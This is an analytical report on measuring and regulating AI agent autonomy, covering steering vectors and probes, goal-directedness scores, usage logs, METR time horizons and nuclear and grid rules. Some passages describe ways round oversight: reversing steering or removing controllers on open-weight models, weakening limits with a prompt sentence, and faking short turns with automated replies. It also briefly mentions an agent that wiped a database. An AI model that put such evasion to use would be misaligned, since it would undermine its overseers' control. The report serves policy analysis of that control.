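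Timing may be harder to fix. In Yap's experiment, steering worked only if it began while the model was processing the prompt, and had no effect if it began once the model was writing its response. A controller that reacted to a high reading halfway through a response might therefore be too late to change the next action. This limit could be peculiar to the design of Qwen, the only model Yap tested.

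In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered 50 behaviours in a small Llama model and found that most traits grew stronger at first and then weakened as they increased the steering strength α. The relevance of the answers averaged 44 out of 100 across all their trials, compared with about 80 when they told a model how to behave. A controller that kept raising α could therefore pass the point where the behaviour peaks while its reading continued to rise. Steering worked better for personality traits and for tendencies such as power-seeking than for imitating famous people, which is encouraging because agency is closer to the first group.

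For safety, the average effect matters less than the exceptions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered 36 behaviours in another small Llama model. On average, steering moved the model in the intended direction, but it had the opposite effect in about a third of individual cases (3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour). A slider that makes an agent ask permission more often overall could still make it less likely to ask before a switching operation that causes a blackout.

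Larger models may partly resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards irrelevant topics. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, corrected itself and gave a better answer in 3.8 per cent of responses, while the others did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised the largest model's rate to 14.8 per cent. Nobody seems to have tested whether models resist changes to their agency in this way, but if they do, a company could weaken a mandatory limit with one sentence in the prompt.

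### Whether equal scores mean equal behaviour

Boddy and Joseph expect their unit to make slider settings "stable across models and deployments". A standard deviation does not guarantee this, because it describes how much one model varies around its own average. Consider two invented models, and suppose that steering works perfectly on both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made without asking, at slider 0 | 40% | 85% |
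| Change for one standard deviation | 20 points | 5 points |
| Decisions made without asking, at slider −1 | 20% | 80% |

Both models comply with a limit of −1, but Model B acts without asking four times as often. A developer could even benefit from a model that hardly varies, because a shift of one standard deviation would then change little.

Researchers adjust the strength for each case. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used different strengths for different models and traits, and in one case for earlier and later versions of the same model. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a direction that controls tool calls also worked on new kinds of task, but the researchers had to reset its strength for tests in other subject areas, using examples from each area.

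A probe's reading may also depend on who trained it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of training prompt accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in how well probes detected deception. Two laboratories could plausibly train different probes for goal persistence and disagree about the same model.

A regulator could solve part of this by defining the units in terms of behaviour, such as how often an agent asks before taking an irreversible action in a standard set of tasks. Developers could then use any method to reach the required rate, including the probe.

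### Orchestration code and access to the weights

A probe measures only the model, so it misses any autonomy that comes from the orchestration code. If that code sends automatic replies, as AutoGen allows, a model with a low reading for independence could ask an engineer whether to open a valve, receive an automatic reply instead of the engineer's answer, and open the valve.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 80 models using records of agents at work. The researchers had to estimate and remove the effects of the task and the surrounding software before they could attribute differences to the models. A regulator would be safer relying on approval steps in the code for known dangerous actions, with a slider that adjusts the model's agency as a backup at most.

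Sliders also require access to a running model's activations. For a proprietary model, normally only the developer or hosting company has this access. A power company that rents the model over the internet would need the supplier's cooperation to check the reading or change the setting, and so would an inspector.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can train probes on it, but can also remove the controller or reverse the direction. Yap's entire project cost about $250 in rented computing, and Yap warns that the same method could override a model's tendency to defer to people. A ceiling on an open-weight model's agency would therefore depend on the honesty of whoever runs it.

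### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness, one part of agency, from a system's behavior, without needing access to its weights. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction based on the goal also gives that side an 80 per cent chance. The score, in natural logarithms, is:

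0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so ten such choices could give 6.9. A legal threshold would have to account for the length of the task.

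This score mixes effort with ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might reach the cheese only 80 per cent of the time while trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with the best it could achieve given its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

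The researchers had models stack simulated blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. To estimate a model's abilities, they tested the parts of the job separately. Suppose two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and a model that measures as well as it can would build one 17 cm tall. If it builds one 16 cm tall, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable. Everitt and colleagues tested models available in early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. The scores themselves are therefore of little use for judging current products.

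Their measure avoids the flaw in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, because a weak agent that does its best can score 1. Setting a maximum permitted score would still be a poor way to limit agency. An agent that checks a pressure gauge five times would score higher than one that checks it once, and a control room needs the agent that checks five times. The danger lies in what an agent is willing to do to reach its goal, which the score does not measure. An agent that would disable an alarm and one that would not could both score 1.

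Later work has questioned how much behaviour can reveal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived theoretical limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either behaviour or probes. The result depends on how finely the observer describes the goal, since winning a tennis match and winning it by a wide margin are different goals that can produce much the same play. This is less of a problem for regulators than for philosophers, because regulators can specify the goal and the test conditions, just as crash tests specify a speed and a barrier.

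Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) take this practical approach in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. Their protocol scores agents on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Lassiter and Bent describe the resulting levels as thresholds for governance. But Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the protocol, and they combine the five scores into one, which again raises the problem of choosing weights.

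In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate simple mazes, and used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of each maze. On average, 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. An evaluator who looked only at behaviour would have mistaken many of these errors for a lack of goal-directedness.

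The same experiments are discouraging for agency sliders. In 11 by 11 mazes, a linear probe identified only 39 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 76 per cent for a non-linear probe. Changing the activations in a single layer did not alter the model's moves. Boddy and Joseph's design depends on linear probes, which would miss much of a model's agency if it is encoded the way these maps are.

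## Measuring autonomy from records of use

An agent's independence depends partly on its users, who may check every step or leave it alone for an hour. An inspector can't tell which from the agent's code or activations, but the company running the agent often can from its records of use. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents built on its Claude models. The paper treats autonomy as a feature of each deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user, so one model can be far more autonomous for one customer than for another.

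Anthropic drew on records from Claude Code, its own coding agent, and from its public API, through which thousands of other companies connect their software to Claude. It can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API records are broader but less detailed, because they show separate requests that Anthropic cannot reliably join into sessions. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude classify each one. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying conversations, and they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

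### How long Claude Code works alone

A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study, while the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic infers that it came partly from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and not only from better models. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, which may have contributed, and people may also have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. A regulator tracking this figure could therefore see it fall simply because new users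 had arrived.

By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. Anthropic describes this as trust building up with experience. It could also reflect which people keep using the tool so heavily. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

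Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Some interruptions had purposes other than checking safety. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 per cent from users who had enough help to continue alone.

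Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than turn length that people could safely intervene less, because it includes a measure of results. It may not apply to power companies, however, since few of them have staff who know an agent as well as its developers do.

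### Risky actions and critical sectors

Claude also scored the sampled API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Some of the groups with high scores are:

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
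| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine monitoring of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. The riskiest groups tended to involve security, financial transactions or medical information. Anthropic believes that many of the security cases were tests.

A financial regulator would be puzzled that an agent trading cryptocurrency by itself got half the risk score of one that shows a medical record to someone who asked for it. Claude scored the actions without fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic says the scores are better for comparing actions than as absolute measurements. Anthropic also can't tell whether the trades were real. Averages can also hide rare high-risk trades, since 99 trades with a risk of 2 and one with a risk of 10 would average 2.08.

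Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Finance, customer service, sales and several other fields each made up a few percentage points at most. Anthropic leaves out any group with too few calls or customers, so an agent used at a handful of power stations might not appear. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make more calls, so one that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single payment.

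About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, although some customers may review the work later, which Anthropic cannot observe. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67 per cent of calls) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent). Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

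### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figure for how much AI agents can do alone comes from the evaluator METR, which introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A horizon is a length of task, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate one:

1. Pay experts to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average their successful times. Where nobody has a reliable time, use an estimate.
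2. Run the agent six times on each task, with nobody helping, and check for runs in which it cheated.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with a horizon of five hours and k equal to 1. It completes 83 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is 75 minutes, and its 99 per cent horizon is only about three minutes.

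Control-room operators would care most about the last figure, which METR does not report. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On tasks about as long as its 50 per cent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest, so a 50 per cent horizon does not mean an even chance on each task.

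A horizon measures capability, because it depends on the difficulty of the work and not on how customers supervise the agent. METR states that it is not how long an agent can act alone. If one bank requires approval for every action and another requires none, their agents have the same horizon as long as they use the same model and tools.

### Horizons in 2026

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By then, models were completing most of METR's tasks, and too few hard ones remained to distinguish between them. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

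METR published a harder set of tasks on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. The models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use.

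The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at 10 hours might then have a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours, which is a wide margin for a legal threshold.

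The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The gap between what agents can do and what people let them do

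Anthropic compares Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with the longest Claude Code turns, which last about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. It concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

The five hours are a person's working time, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that did a five-hour job in 42 minutes without stopping would be working at its full horizon, and there would be no gap. Anthropic says the figures are not directly comparable, so its case depends on the smooth rise in turn length and the results from its own staff.

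Whether a model can "handle" more freedom also depends on how many failures are acceptable. On tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, a model fails half the time, which may be acceptable when it drafts a program that somebody will test, but not when it switches a power line.

OpenAI's records of its own researchers show delegated work more directly. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In November 2026 OpenAI published new data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents finished 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026)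 reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from the same data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam finds, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His comparison relies on horizons inferred from a general index of benchmark scores, which adds some uncertainty but is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If he is right, much of the apparent overhang comes from measuring models on tidy tasks.

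Users have continued to delegate more to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This split comes closer to measuring agency than turn length does, because it records who decided how to do the work.

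### Whether longer turns mean more risk

A longer turn gives an agent more time to act on a mistake before anyone notices. Turn length is otherwise a weak indicator of danger, since the agent that wiped PocketOS's database did so with a single call.

Duration also depends on speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes with the same actions. Ten copies of an agent working in parallel for five minutes can do as much as one working for 50. An agent that waits half an hour for a test to finish has a long turn but does almost nothing in it.

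Anthropic's study cannot show how turn length relates to risk, because it measured turn length in Claude Code and risk in the API sample, where turns are not visible. The later data give some reason to doubt a simple link between the two. Sessions with expert users had about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, and succeeded more often. The longest chains of actions therefore tend to occur in sessions with people who are better able to spot a mistake. In a critical sector, a regulator would learn more from the number of irreversible actions between human checks than from the length of turns in minutes.

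### Approval of every action

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because it expects such a requirement to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules based on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Its doubt about constant approval is supported by its separate finding that human reviewers missed most dangerous commands.

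The advice suits software development better than running a substation. A programmer can test code and discard it before release, so stepping in late often does little harm. Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep approving each action for longer in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic does not discuss physical equipment, where an engineer who intervenes after a breaker has opened is too late.

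If only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a narrower rule requiring approval for those alone would interrupt fewer than one call in a hundred. An agent built to send payments might still need approval for nearly everything it does, but approval is also most useful for such agents.

### What a regulator could do with the records

A regulator can't use usage records to decide whether to admit an agent to a power station, because the records don't exist until the agent works there, but it could use them to expand the agent's permissions in stages. Suppose the regulator lets an agent propose switching operations for six months, with an engineer approving each one. If the logs show that engineers approved 99 per cent of the proposals within two seconds, the approval step is probably a formality, even though a code-based score would still count it in full. The regulator could then demand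 better supervision before allowing the agent to do more.

The operator of an AI agent often has useful records that the model's developer lacks. For example, a bank running an agent can link its API requests to one another and see whether a trade went through, but Anthropic cannot. A regulator would therefore need logs from both the operator and the developer. It would also need records of agents that run unattended, which both of Anthropic's Claude Code datasets leave out. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity, and it is presumably the most autonomous share.

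Companies choose what to publish. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that the public needs to know how AI is driving research inside the leading laboratories. But The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts of success rates exclude uncertain outcomes. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detail than OpenAI. Each company also picks its own definitions, so one firm's "intervention" may not match another's. A legal duty to report would have to define the terms and let an inspector check a sample of the raw logs.

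An agent's logs may not show who acted, on what authority and for what reason. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 test cases to examine whether records can establish these facts. Checks that confirmed only that a log existed wrongly treated the evidence as sufficient in 75 per cent of cases. Rules for a critical sector would have to list what each log entry must contain, including the name of the person who approved the action.

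Companies could also game a limit based on turn length. A turn ends when the agent asks a question, so a company could have it ask "Shall I continue?" every ten minutes and supply an automatic reply. The recorded turns would be short even if the agent ran all night without anyone watching.

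## Energy: nuclear plants and electricity grids

Chan and colleagues would exclude highly agentic systems from several sectors, including energy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, set out five levels of AI autonomy in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, but no legal duty depends on them. Cybersecurity agencies in seven countries have since issued voluntary guidance to power companies and other industrial operators on where AI should not act alone.

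### The NRC's five levels

The examples in the table are illustrations, except for the reactor protection system at Level 0, which the NRC uses to explain how automation differs from autonomy.

| Level | What it covers | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, AI not used | No AI or autonomy | A protection system shuts down the reactor when a reading passes a fixed limit |
| 1, insight | AI helps people decide, with no effect on safety, security or control of the plant | A model sorts old maintenance reports by topic |
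| 2, collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety; a person checks them and carries them out | A model recommends isolating a leaking pump, and an operator closes the valves |
| 3, operation | AI decides and acts under human oversight | A model adjusts the reactor's output to follow demand while an operator watches |
| 4, fully autonomous | AI runs and adapts the plant without relying on a person | A small reactor at a remote mine runs with nobody in the control room |

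Level 0 on the NRC's scale includes some very independent machines. A reactor protection system acts without waiting for human approval, so it would be at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The NRC treats it as automation because engineers fixed its rule in advance. By the NRC's definition, training on data determines both when an autonomous system acts and what it does. The NRC's levels therefore grade how much a plant relies on AI rather than how little it relies on people.

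Some systems fit neither the definition of fixed automation nor that of an autonomous system. One example is a trained model that decides when to stop a pump and can do nothing else. It fits neither definition because training has determined the timing but not the action. The model could still stop the pump at a dangerous moment.

There is a similar gap between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 a person carries out the system's recommendation, and at Level 3 the system makes the decision alone. An agent that asks for approval and then closes the valve itself fits neither level, and many agents with a human in the loop work this way. Level 3 also includes both systems that give the operator a minute to veto each action and systems that only report afterwards.

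### Whether any duty depends on the level

The NRC says that higher levels may require greater scrutiny, but it published the plan in a series of reports that cannot impose requirements. Only laws, regulations, licences and orders can do that. A plant that wanted to install a Level 3 system would probably need the NRC's approval, because of what the system could do to the reactor rather than because of its level. In California, by contrast, a car's SAE level determines whether its maker needs a permit.

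The levels have served mainly to organise discussion. The NRC's page for its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a September 2023 meeting agenda that calls them a "starting point" for considering what matters at each level. The NRC then reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI.

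That review still identified 71 guides with possible gaps, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a presentation by an NRC data scientist. Some guides assume that a person will perform a task by hand. Others describe how to keep the control room habitable, with clean air and low radiation. Nuclear Engineering International explains that if a plant ran autonomously, that guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

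An NRC working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred guidance, such as a desk guide for staff or a general guide to AI, and considered new regulations and doing nothing less desirable. The five levels are therefore unlikely to become law soon. The NRC's newer *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, covers the agency's own use of AI.

### Separating autonomy from consequences

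The 2023 levels combine how independently a system acts with how much harm it could do. A program that reorders office supplies unsupervised has no clear place on the scale, because its effects fit Level 1 but it acts too independently for that level. The NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) put independence and potential harm on separate axes in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The examples in the top row are illustrations.

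| | AI informs a person's decision | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety or security | Region 1: searching old manuals | Region 2: adjusting the heating in an office block |
| Failure could seriously affect safety or security | Region 3: helping to design safety systems | Region 4: controlling or protecting the reactor |

In region 3, people have time to check the output, although a mistake they miss could still be serious. In region 4, they may be able to check it in principle, but not fast enough to matter. The AI then has to work properly, or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails.

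An advisory system can be more dangerous than its region suggests. The three regulators describe an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance records and finds work the plant could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine might shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown could force the reactor to shut down too, which would put extra demands on its safety systems. The AI does not operate any equipment, so a limit on its autonomy would not prevent this.

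More autonomy can also make a plant safer. Workers handle some radioactive materials through gloves fixed in the wall of a sealed box. A machine that took over this work would reduce their radiation dose, and the regulators suggest that this benefit could far outweigh the risk of the machine damaging the box. For other uses, they say, the consequences of failure may be so serious that a company would struggle to justify using AI at all. They also say that the paper does not set requirements or give guidance, and that the diagram does not quantify risk.

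The ONR has since examined two possible uses of AI with nuclear companies. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes both, a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and a model that helps to sort radioactive waste. Each model does a single task and stops learning once training ends. The ONR found no fundamental conflict between these uses and existing British rules, which set safety goals and leave companies to show how they will meet them.

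The project aimed to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and low stakes to more ambitious ones. Little evidence supports going much further. The ONR also summarises research it commissioned, which found no suitable way yet to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. The research found more promise in AI working alongside conventional technology, and the ONR now sees signs that careful design could make some such systems safe enough.

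An international group of regulators, plant operators and technologists studied AI that monitors a plant in real time. They similarly concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output is not enough for high-stakes uses (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). If a plant relied on AI to run closer to its operating limits, they also wanted independent barriers, such as a physics model or fixed rules to check the output.

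### Reactors that do not need an operator

Some binding nuclear rules depend on human involvement, but they use a different test from the five levels. Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors, reduces the need for site-specific operator licences at certain plants, mainly those whose core safety functions do not rely on people, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Companies can also use safety analyses to justify their own staffing arrangements, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

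On May 1, 2026, the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors and other designs whose accidents would have limited consequences, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. The NRC says applicants could include features that let a reactor run autonomously or under remote control. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) has a separate licensing section for "operator-dependent facilities".

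An agency threshold would tighten the rules as an AI system became more independent of people, while Parts 53 and 57 relax some rules for plants that don't need people to keep them safe. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a plant can be safe without operators for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, its coolant might circulate by natural convection, which would cool the reactor even if all the pumps stopped.

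A reactor that stays safe when nobody acts may not stay safe when an AI system takes a wrong action, so applicants would have to show that it is safe in both cases. According to Power Magazine, under Part 57 the NRC could base its analysis on the worst hypothetical accident instead of many separate ones. That analysis would also cover the AI system's mistakes, as long as none of them could cause a worse accident.

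### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from the US and six allied countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as turbines, valves and switches. The principles apply to water works and factories as well as power companies.

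CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It reasons that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm to people or property. The advice doesn't specify a level of autonomy or capability, so it would restrict a more independent model no more than a weaker one.

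It is less clear what counts as a safety decision. CISA lists better maintenance schedules among the benefits of language models and agents, but the turbine example shows that a maintenance schedule can affect a reactor's safety. A cautious company would have to check how each recommendation could affect safety, even if it looked routine.

CISA tells operators to "limit", but not ban, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It warns that problems can grow before anyone notices them. Where AI changes the control logic (the instructions that determine how equipment responds), CISA suggests adding points at which a person steps in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a different result.

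CISA also wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the change, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails.

CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need during a failure, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings. A regulator could reasonably ask a power company to run the plant manually, without its AI, from time to time, since a written fallback plan does not show that staff can carry it out.

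The most enforceable advice may be about network connections. CISA prefers systems that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way back in. An agent set up this way can recommend opening a circuit breaker but cannot open it. An inspector can check the connection without judging the model's reliability or agency.

CISA states that the document imposes no requirements. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classifies AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply as high-risk.

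### Advice and control on the grid

Whether an AI system gives advice or controls equipment depends largely on where it is connected. CISA uses a standard model of industrial networks to show established and potential uses:

| Part of the network | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| Sensors and other field devices | They supply data for training models |
| Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
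| Control systems for one process | Models spot early signs of a fault and alert operators |
| Systems for a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| Business networks | Language models and agents improve office and engineering work |

Only the models in local controllers, which are small predictive models built for narrow tasks, may act on equipment directly. Language models typically stay on the business network, where they may work with data exported from the control systems. CISA also reports that suppliers increasingly build AI into equipment, including models that predict changes in the grid's frequency. A power company could therefore acquire AI without intending to, so CISA advises companies to demand details about the AI in their equipment and keep the ability to switch it off.

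CISA's worked example of an advisory system is a model that predicts when an industrial generator will fail. The fictional company in the example has targets of 30 days' warning, 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The main risk, that a wrong prediction might lead the company to replace parts too early, is modest. A missed fault would be more serious, but the company's usual inspections could still find it.

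Researchers have proposed giving AI agents a larger role in running electricity grids. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys this work alongside research on vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and finds the same three weaknesses in all four fields. Agents lack field-specific safety guarantees that hold when conditions change or someone attacks them, researchers have no standard way to test whether an agent deserves trust, and human oversight is inadequate. The paper recommends graded certification like that used in aviation. This would make more sense for a grid than a single limit on agency, because grid tasks differ so much in what can go wrong.

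### Why a relay cannot wait for approval

Grids already depend on machines that act without human approval. When a tree falls on a power line, a very large current can flow through the tree to the ground. A protective relay measures the current and, if it exceeds a limit that engineers chose beforehand, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. On a high-voltage line this often takes about a tenth of a second.

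A person would need several seconds just to read the alarm. The heat produced in a conductor is

E = I²Rt

where I is the current, R is the resistance and t is the time. If approval took ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second, the same current would produce 100 times as much heat. The fault could also disturb generators elsewhere and spread the failure across the grid.

A rule that required human approval of every automatic action would therefore ban one of the grid's main safety devices. The rule should instead require approval at a point where people have time to give it. The times below are approximate.

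| Task | Time available | When a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a damaged line | A fraction of a second | When setting the relay |
| Matching generation to demand | Seconds | When setting the limits for automatic control |
| Rerouting power around an overloaded line | Minutes | Before each action |
| Scheduling maintenance | Days or weeks | Before adopting each schedule |

The NRC describes AI as going beyond "defined results and scenarios", which excludes a relay that follows a fixed rule. CISA focuses on machine learning and language models, but it also describes some fixed industrial control programs and safety systems as AI that does not use machine learning. A law that combined CISA's broader description with mandatory approval could accidentally ban ordinary relays.

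Exempting fixed automation would leave open how to treat a relay that contains a trained model. Nobody could approve its decisions in time, so evidence of its reliability would have to come from tests before installation. A conventional relay beside it could act if the model missed a fault, but would not stop the model from disconnecting a healthy line, which can also cause a blackout if it happens at several places at once.

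Language models are generally too slow to replace a relay, but an agent could change a relay's settings. Suppose a relay disconnects a line at 1,000 amperes and an agent raises the setting to 5,000. The relay would then fail to disconnect the line during a fault of 3,000 amperes, perhaps months later. Under Osogami's autonomy limit, the change would count as one action, however many times the relay later used the new setting. An engineer would have plenty of time to review such a change, so a regulator could require approval for every one without slowing the relay.

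## Finance: when an agent must ask for human approval

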